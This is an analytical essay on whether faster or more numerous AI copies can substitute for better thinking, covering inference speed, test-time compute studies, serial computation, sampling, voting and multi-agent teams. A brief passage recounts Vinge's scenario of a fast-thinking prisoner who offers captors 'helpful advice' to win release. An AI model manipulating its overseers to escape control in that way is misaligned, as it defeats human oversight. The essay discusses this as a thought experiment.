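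A doubled price roughly matches the corrected figures for Epoch's rack, where a 2.6-fold gain in speed cut output by a little over half. The match could be a coincidence, because the companies don't publish their batch sizes and may set prices by what customers will pay. Still, it suggests that running a model two or three times faster is affordable, but that running it thirty times faster on the same hardware would not be.

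The premium for speed is larger per hour than per token. A copy that writes 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token costs five times as much per hour. If it finishes the job in 40% of the time, the whole job costs only twice as much.

Customers may also get less than the advertised maximum. OpenAI advertises speeds up to 2.5 times faster for GPT-5.6 Sol, but guarantees only more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI companies, reports about 84 tokens per second for the fast version of Astra on live traffic. That is less than 20% faster than the standard speed measured by Artificial Analysis, although the two figures cover different requests, so they aren't strictly comparable.

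Anthropic's fast mode mainly speeds up writing and does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Switching it on in the middle of a conversation is expensive because Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so the customer pays the fast price for the model to read the entire conversation again.

### Why clock rates mislead

Some people infer a far greater speed advantage from the hardware. A processor's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while brain cells typically fire between one and a hundred times per second, which seems to imply that an AI thinks millions of times faster than a person.

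Ege Erdil argued against this inference in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), because nothing useful happens in a single clock tick. On an Nvidia A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation in a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million ticks, per token, so the model writes 50 tokens per second. Services now run at about twice that speed.

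An engineer who works on AI chips replied that much faster hardware is possible. In his design, every weight would have its own multiplying circuit, so nothing would have to wait for memory. He estimated that it could run a model at about a million times the speed of the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as one Nvidia H100. Another participant objected that signals can't cross so much silicon quickly enough. A chip with $10^{15}$ circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to around 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of small chips with optical links. But signals would still take time to travel between the chips, which would delay every token.

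The engineer didn't expect anyone to build his machine, because slower systems that batch many users' requests on shared hardware earn more from the same silicon and power. This supports the essayist Gwern's point that the speed of ChatGPT and other current services is a poor guide to how fast a human-level AI could run. No law of nature limits thought to human speed, and circuits switch far faster than brain cells. This doesn't contradict Erdil, who was describing the systems of 2024. An owner who badly needed one very fast mind, and had enough hardware to run it inefficiently, could run it much faster than the services that companies sell.

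Erdil prefers to compare total computation. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, that is enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and he concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But the brain figure is very uncertain, and total computation is an odd measure of speed because it adds up the work of all copies. A million slow copies would count as faster than a thousand quick ones, even if none of the slow ones could answer a question in time.

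### Time to a finished task

Tokens per second can also be misleading. A model that writes 100 tokens per second takes ten minutes on a task if it needs 60,000 tokens, while a model half as fast takes five minutes if it needs only 15,000. It is fairer to compare the time each system takes to finish the same task to the same standard. Artificial Analysis publishes a figure of this kind, dividing the number of tokens a model writes per task by its speed.

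A system that produces words six times as fast as a person thinks them isn't necessarily six times as fast at the work, and the difference can be large. At 50 tokens per second, GPT-5 would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to write the 100,000 to a million tokens that it typically used on METR's one-hour tasks. This probably overstates the time, because some of those tokens may be text that the model read, which is much faster than writing.

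OpenAI reports a gain of this kind for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations. Astra may be faster partly because it uses fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis found that it used fewer than any other agent in its coding index. Google now describes speed in these terms too. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises "fast end-to-end task completion" and compares the model with "larger, slower" ones that score slightly higher.

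An AI can match human experts at a task and still be slower than they are. Erdil gave chess as an example, in reply to a commenter who claimed that whenever AI has managed to do a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Programs on ordinary computers could also play at the level of the best humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think, so they were too slow to win a normal game. The next AI to match human experts at something may also be slower than they are at first, if it gets there by writing out very long chains of reasoning.

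### Delays that a faster model can't remove

Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes thinking and writing code, then waits another 10 minutes for the code's tests to run. In a fast mode that generates tokens 2.5 times as quickly, the thinking and writing take 12 minutes and the whole job takes 22. The owner pays twice as much for tokens and the job finishes 1.8 times as fast. At 30 times the original speed, the job would still take 11 minutes, because the tests take 10.

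Engineers can reduce some of this waiting. OpenAI released the Astra model with a new version of the harness (the software around the model) that it uses for computer tasks. Together, they finished tasks in Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as the existing setup with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gain came from the improved harness and did not require a new model.

Experiments are harder to speed up. More chips can shorten experiments that run on computers, but the AI researchers need chips too. Dean expects a leading company to use 35% of its compute for experiments by late 2027, up from 5% in 2025, and only about 6% for running the AI researchers who design them. If the company gave the researchers more, they would have more ideas but less compute to test them. Adding chips alone can't speed up physical experiments. The engineer with the million-fold design said his machine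 might let a robot's controller respond a million times faster, but the robot's motors could not move its arm that fast, and its camera would still have to collect enough light for each picture. He thought research and development would run into such limits at much smaller gains in speed.

People cause the other long delays. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, when someone is waiting for the model, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does by itself. Speed matters less when the model has to wait for a person. If a manager approves an agent's changes once a day, changes that take ten minutes to make go live no sooner than changes that take an hour. The company could skip the approval, but then nobody would look at the changes before they took effect.

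## Can faster thinking make up for worse thinking?

A faster system gets more thinking done before a deadline, and current models can solve many problems they would otherwise get wrong if they think for longer. Speed can therefore make up for a lack of ability, but only on problems where the system has a method that will eventually reach the answer and finds its mistakes faster than it makes them. On other problems, a faster system reaches the limit of its ability sooner.

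### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to his release. Three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the captors. Vinge called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity".

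Vinge thought that "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different from a human mind running faster, and used a dog to explain why. He asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would produce any human insight, and clearly expected that it would not. At a million times normal speed, the experiment would take less than nine hours. He added that the result might be different if someone "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up.

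In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but denied that faster chips would be enough, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He pointed out that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher on them. He noted that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years, and suggested that it might learn to play decent chess, since damaged human brains can recover surprising abilities. He added that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

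The processor is a poor analogy for the dog because it runs a speech program that somebody has already written, while the dog has no chess program to run. Speed does raise scores on timed tests, but only up to what the same person would get with unlimited time. Yampolskiy is right that nobody has run the experiment, but his dog gets thousands of years of teaching as well as speed, which makes it more like Vinge's rewired dog than an ordinary dog thinking fast.

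### Speeding up the mind or the world

Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if an agent (anything that observes and acts) and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. For example, people in a simulated world wouldn't notice if it ran twice as fast, unless they could see a clock outside it.

Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each action it takes, as if slow colleagues had started answering immediately. Its decisions become better informed but less carefully reasoned. Speeding up only the agent, as with Vinge's prisoner, gives it more time to think about each observation. It should then make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same few facts.

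Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, so a faster chip lets them make more intelligent decisions in the same time. In chess, an extreme case, a program that knew only the rules could play perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game, though this would take far too much computation in practice. Unlike a dog that thinks faster, this program has a method that makes progress with every step and a way to recognise a win. On more realistic and complex problems, especially those that involve learning, programs often stop improving before they reach the best possible result.

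Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The measure that he developed with Shane Legg doesn't draw one. It scores an agent $\pi$ by its average performance across all environments $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected performance in environment $\mu$, and the weight $w_\mu$ is larger for simpler environments. If some environments have deadlines, a faster agent scores higher without being better at anything else. Defining quality as success with ample time separates it from speed, but only by convention. Hutter had no doubt that the two differ, since he wrote that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster.

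### What better thinking consists of

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reviews research on human experts to estimate how capable AI might become. Experts do well mainly because they have better *mental representations*, structures in memory that they use to understand a situation and predict what will happen next. An experienced firefighter who has to lift someone from a difficult spot can picture where to attach a harness and whether it would press dangerously on the person's body. A novice who reasons for longer may still do badly because he doesn't know which facts matter.

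Good representations also help an expert choose what to try. Sotala noted that theorem-proving programs can often identify which steps are valid but not which are worth taking. A faster program can try more sequences of steps, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with each added step, so even a large gain in speed may let it search only a few steps further.

Another part of quality is noticing one's own errors. Sotala describes a study of children learning musical instruments in which some made far fewer mistakes the second time they played a piece. The slower learners seemed either not to notice their mistakes or to forget them by the next attempt.

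Noticing errors matters most in long tasks, where a system has to stay coherent over many steps. If each of $k$ steps has a chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong and ruining the result, and the system notices and repairs a fraction $d$ of its errors, then its chance of success is

$$p = \big(1 - \varepsilon(1-d)\big)^k$$

If a system has a 1% chance of error at each step and repairs none of its errors, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 0.004% of the time. It would need about 23,000 attempts on average to complete the longer task once, so it would have to run 23,000 times faster to match a system that never fails. A 2,000-step task would take about 540 million attempts. A system that repairs nine errors in ten would need fewer than three attempts at the 1,000-step task. In reality errors aren't independent, and a system that misunderstands a task may fail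 every time. Still, the calculation shows that catching more errors can help more than a very large gain in speed.

An AI can also acquire better representations. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) used Sotala's work to answer the dog argument, which Sotala hadn't discussed. They argued that powerful representations might let an AI quickly surpass people in quality of thinking. They added that the possibility of emulating a human brain further weakens the dog argument, presumably because the emulation would have human abilities from the start.

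This reply keeps Vinge's premise that speed alone isn't enough, but adds that speed can help an AI improve the quality of its thinking. Sotala estimated that the Go program AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total before it beat Lee Sedol, who had been a professional for about twenty years. AlphaGo could practise quickly because it played against itself and got the result as soon as each game ended. Weather forecasters also improve with practice, because they soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often never find out, so much of their work gives them little chance to improve. A faster analyst would write more reports without learning which were wrong. Sotala expected AI to partly overcome this problem by predicting events in existing records and then checking what happened, as chess students do when they guess the moves in grandmasters' games.

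### How accuracy changes with thinking time

Researchers can measure what extra thinking achieves by testing language models that reason before they answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks and allowed far more tokens than usual. Each attempt on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, could use 10 million tokens, while published tests typically allowed about 1 million. The limit on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, was 5 million tokens, compared with a typical 64,000.

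Accuracy on both kept rising well past the usual token limits, as it did on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A low score can therefore mean that a model ran out of tokens on problems it could have solved. Gains on some other benchmarks were weaker.

The models reasoned in separate stretches, which McFadyen and colleagues limited to 16,000 tokens each because earlier results suggested that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaked there. A model could use tools on some benchmarks, replace old text with a summary when it ran out of room, and submit up to 999 answers to a problem. In half of the main runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software. Some of the gain on those two benchmarks therefore came from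 an automatic grader, which few people have for their own questions, although programmers can often use tests for this purpose.

Models also got stuck. The researchers had a second model stop any run in which three answers in a row meant the same thing. More time helps a system little if it can't come up with anything new to try.

On easy problems, the gains from extra compute end early. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models. Accuracy on simpler mathematics levelled off below $10^{16}$ FLOP per question, which is about 50,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, rose more steeply with compute. But each model appears only once per benchmark, so the curve partly shows that better models use more compute.

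Hard puzzles can defeat a model even when it thinks for longer. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 76.2% to zero. Across the models in the study, average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. These results compare different puzzles, so they don't show how the models would have done with ten times as long on the same one, though the paper takes them as a sign of fundamental limits. Even the highest average, 61,000 tokens, is about a hundredth of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed.

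### When more thinking makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested models on very easy questions with distracting details. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several irrelevant statements about probability, and then ask how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it hardly reasoned, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The simple answer often appeared in the models' reasoning before they returned to the distractions.

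OpenAI's o3 resisted the distractions better, but it often missed the simple answer when an easy question resembled a famous paradox. Its accuracy went up when added distractions made the resemblance harder to see. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to abandon a sensible first guess for a misleading clue. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

The results are stronger evidence when the researchers told the models how long to think, because those tests show the effect of more thinking. The researchers also let each model answer a question five times at whatever length it chose, and compared the short answers with the long ones. In that comparison, a long answer might be wrong because the model thought too much, or it might be long because the model had already gone wrong. The distinction mattered for logic puzzles, where several models did better when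 told to think longer, but most did worse on the answers they themselves made longer. The models date from 2025 or before, and on ordinary arithmetic tests they stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

Other research has found similar declines. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared ordinary reasoning with an ideal strategy that stops each attempt when it first reaches the correct answer. More computation improved the ordinary results, but they stayed below the ideal, so the models were sometimes finding the right answer and then losing it. A real system couldn't follow the ideal strategy, because it would have to know the answer in advance. To get closer to it, the system would need to be better at recognising when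 it was right, which is a matter of quality.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give up promising lines of thought too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on models that do this. Their wrong answers used 225% more tokens than their right ones. Much of the extra thinking went into starting again, as the models switched between ideas 418% more often in their wrong answers.

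*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the decline, using a simplified system that refines its answer over $t$ steps. The quality of the system's training depends on $\tau$, the diversity of the tasks it learned from. When $\tau$ is below a critical value $\tau_c$, refinement helps up to an optimal number of steps $t^*$, then amplifies the errors left over from training. As $\tau$ approaches $\tau_c$, $t^*$ grows without limit. In this model, the quality of training determines how much thinking time the system can use, so a poorly trained system can't catch up just by running faster.

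### Problems that need steps in sequence

Some problems take time that no other resource can replace. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. An easy puzzle has many blanks that can be filled in independently, while a hard one requires a long chain of deductions. A large set of easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra workers speed up only the easy ones.

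The formal version counts how many rounds of work have to follow one another. A problem with an input of size $N$ is *parallel* if a circuit can solve it in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a power of $\log N$, with a number of operations per round that grows no faster than a power of $N$. Adding a million numbers is parallel, because half a million workers can each add one pair, half as many can then add the results in pairs, and so on until they have the total after 20 rounds. A problem that isn't parallel is *inherently serial*. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

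A likely example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Finding a cell's colour a million rows later seems to require working through the rows in between. Predicting the exact motion of many colliding particles is similar. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and planning, also have this structure, so adding parallel computation will not be enough for them.

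A language model runs through a fixed number of layers, one after another, to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can't solve inherently serial problems in general, however well it is trained. Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token can build on the last. A small model that writes out its steps can therefore solve problems that a much larger model couldn't answer immediately. To solve them without writing out steps, the larger model might have to be exponentially larger.

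Repeating a process doesn't always add useful depth. Diffusion models repeatedly refine a whole answer at once, but Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this adds only a fixed amount of serial computation. One diffusion language model did about as well with 32 rounds of refinement as with 1,024.

Experiments mostly fit the hypothesis. In data that Liu and colleagues took from earlier work, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks, with the same total number of tokens. Majority voting is one of the simplest ways to combine several attempts. In the board game Hex, programs at every level of training played better when they searched further ahead, and they played perfectly only with search. Thinking time made up for some missing training, though in Hex a program can simulate moves exactly.

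The theory covers only the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems that take an exponential number of operations, the total amount of computation matters more than the order in which the operations run.

Better thinking can't remove steps from an inherently serial problem unless it finds a special case or an acceptable approximation. If a simulation needs a million dependent steps, a system that takes a millisecond per step will finish in about 17 minutes, while a smarter system that takes a second per step will need about eleven and a half days.

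### Fast agents against slower experts

METR's 2024 study RE-Bench compared fast AI agents with slower human experts on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents.

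The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts. This gave them a large early lead, partly because people need time to read the task and set up their tools. But the experts gained more from additional time, and the agents fell behind, which suggests that the agents used what they had learned less well.

The agents used models that are now two years old. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and found that with large token budgets, newer models usually solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. The institute has also tested models on attacks against simulated computer networks, one of which has 32 stages and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations.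 These tests show that models have become better at making use of long working times, an ability that the 2024 agents lacked. But no human contestants worked for the same number of hours, so the tests don't show when, or whether, experts would now overtake the agents.

### When time can replace ability

A mediocre programmer looking for a bug may need twenty times as many tries as an excellent one. He can still finish as soon if he works twenty times faster, provided that a failed try loses only time and a reliable test shows when he has succeeded. A fast AI with modest ability can do well on this kind of problem, especially if it also learns from its failures.

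Suppose a fast but mediocre programmer has to design a database that a company will depend on for ten years. He may produce a plausible design in an hour, but no test will show him in advance that it's wrong. Thinking for another hundred hours helps only if he can see what is wrong with his own work. If the fault comes from something he doesn't understand, the extra thinking may make him more confident in the design. Other tasks, such as negotiations, may not allow a second try.

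Improving the quality of thinking saves time more reliably than extra time makes up for poor thinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. A better model can solve the same problems in fewer steps and use the time it saves on problems the weaker model would not have solved at any speed.

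## Can many copies make up for one better mind?

Many copies of a weaker model can match a better one if the work splits into independent parts, or if only one attempt needs to succeed and somebody can tell which one did. But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, and adding more copies usually doesn't help with those. When each step of a task depends on the last, a team of copies often does worse than one copy working alone.

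### When one success is enough

If each copy has a chance $p$ of solving a problem, and $k$ copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each copy has a 2% chance of success ($p = 0.02$) and the attempts are independent, at least one of a hundred copies will succeed about 87% of the time.

This assumes that the model has the same 2% chance on every problem. Suppose instead that half the problems are impossible for it and that it has a 4% chance on each of the others. Its average on a single try is still 2%, but a hundred copies would solve only about 49% of the problems, and even a million could never solve more than half. A test that allows one try per problem would give both models the same score.

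Real models are closer to the second case. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt, so repeated attempts let a much weaker model surpass it. But if the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem, 27 attempts would have solved 99% of them. Its chance of solving many of the remaining 44% must have been tiny or zero.

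Across several sets of mathematics and programming problems, each tenfold increase in attempts often raised the share of problems solved by a roughly constant number of percentage points, so each additional copy achieved less than the one before. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of them, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on too little code.

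Extra attempts can also be cheaper than a better model. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Whether a smaller model with more attempts does better than a larger one depends on the task. With the same amount of computation, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved more math word problems than the 70-billion version, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better choice. Companies have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the numbers have changed, but extra attempts still eventually stop helping for the same reason.

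### Finding the right answer in the pile

Brown and colleagues use *coverage* to mean the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. High coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a software project's tests can run on every proposed repair. In fields with such tools, higher coverage means more solved problems.

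Without such a tool, most of the benefit disappears. On problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then had to choose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The right answer was nearly always in the pile, but neither method could reliably pick it out. (Coverage on MATH probably includes some lucky guesses, since it counts any attempt with the right final answer. Even a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57%.)

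The rarer right answers are, the more accurate the checker has to be. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model is right 2% of the time, about two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right one time in a thousand, only about one in eleven is. Running more copies produces more accepted answers but doesn't increase the proportion that are right. Relying on many attempts by a weak model therefore requires a nearly perfect checker. Such checkers exist for formal proofs. Software tests are less reliable because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and nobody has anything comparable for a business strategy or a negotiating position.

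A copy of the model can check the other copies' work, but it may share the misconception that caused their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the use of one model to grade other models' multiple-choice answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and its scores were especially inflated for models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down whenever they were right and it was wrong. A weak checker can therefore reject the correct answers that the extra copies were run to find.

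### Why copies make poor voters

Copies can choose an answer by majority vote without needing a checker. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if every voter is independently right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. With 101 voters who each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If each of 101 voters has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, one copy gets 50% of them right on average, and so does a vote among 101 copies. Voting selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

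In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a model, using 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average. At least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time, but a vote among five copies scored only 34.1%. Fortuna and Bertalanič could predict the results of voting to within half a percentage point, on average, by assuming that copies answered each question independently. Copies could therefore make the same mistakes without influencing one another, because they found the same questions hard.

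Fortuna and Bertalanič asked the models to answer before explaining, which leaves little room for variety. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on the same problems had a very different result, with voting raising accuracy by 17.9 points, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). In that experiment, the models reasoned before answering. Their reasoning went wrong in different places, so the wrong votes were split among different answers while the right votes agreed. Voting can correct slips of this kind, but not a misunderstanding that most of the copies share. It also helps less as a model's single attempts improve.

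An owner could poll different models instead of copies of one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The same pattern appears outside Colombian law. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, a team of leading models from different companies will be less varied than the number of companies suggests.

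Numerical estimates have a similar problem. Averaging cancels random errors, but only to the extent that they are independent. If the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $N$ copies reduces random error as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are worth two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for votes and compares such a group to an echo chamber.

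At a country fair Francis Galton described in 1907, the median guess of an ox's weight was within 0.8% of the truth because some people guessed too high and others too low. Copies of a model tend to err in the same direction. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and population, biases that a model's copies shared made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A team of five small models from different families beat each of its members on these estimates, but on questions with a single right answer, mixed teams didn't beat their strongest member.

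### Dividing the work

Copies can also work on different parts of a task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most carefully controlled comparison so far, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They set a single agent against teams of up to four. In some teams the members worked alone and an aggregator joined their results together. In others a coordinator handed out the work and checked it, the members debated among themselves, or the team combined both methods. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates, with the team figures taken from the best and worst of the four arrangements:

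| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at a company's filings and a third at its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and didn't get far into any of them.

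The planning task was to craft objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

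Across all tasks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, with results ranging from 81% better to 70% worse. More capable models did better in every arrangement, while the number of agents had no detectable effect of its own. Adding agents tended to hurt when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in held-out tests, and the best team improved on a single agent at office tasks even though the single agent already solved 62.9% of them. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so differences of a point or two there mean little.

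Because the compute budget was fixed, a team had to share the thinking that a single agent had to itself, so each member could take fewer steps. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an owner divides a given amount of compute among several copies. An owner with idle chips could give every member a full budget, and the teams would probably lose less, but a second agent still wouldn't help much on the stone wall.

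Communication takes more work as a team grows. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. If every agent can talk to every other, four agents form 6 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. With a coordinator, each agent needs only one connection, but the coordinator has to read every report. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this overhead for teams that built web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, but teams of that size did not necessarily build the best applications.

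*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of language models to computer networks, which have long had the same problems. Two members may work from conflicting versions of the same information, or everyone may have to wait for the slowest member. It also notes that teams have an advantage when a text is too long for one agent to hold in context, because they can divide it up.

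Mistakes can spread too, because one agent's error can ruin the work that others build on it. In a study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The researchers also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, and they didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis included other factors.

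Teams of different models often fail to use their best member. Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. (The same habit made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the group.)

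Identical copies are equally expert, but one may happen to find an answer that the others missed. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of revision, the accuracy of five-copy teams on school arithmetic rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. Almost none of this gain depended on team size, since copies gained 26.5 points with one other copy and 26.6 with 29 others. Much of the gain probably came from letting copies reconsider answers they had been made to give immediately. A single copy with five times as many tokens gained 12.4 points.

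### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played a game of chess against Garry Kasparov online, choosing their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a similar crowd.

Kasparov's opponents were much better organised than Karpov's. They had four young advisers, a discussion forum, a day for each move and help from chess programs. One of the advisers, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a shared record of every promising line and the replies that refuted it, so people could build on each other's analysis instead of repeating it. She found the unusual tenth move that made the game difficult for Kasparov, and the crowd followed her recommendation on every move from then until the fiftieth, while grandmasters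 began sending her their ideas. The World's good play came more from this organised search than from the vote.

Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after move 50. On move 54 another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, suggested a move that would have kept it drawn, but Krush recommended a different one. Most voters couldn't tell that Bacrot's move was the right one, and the crowd followed Krush. From there Kasparov could force a win.

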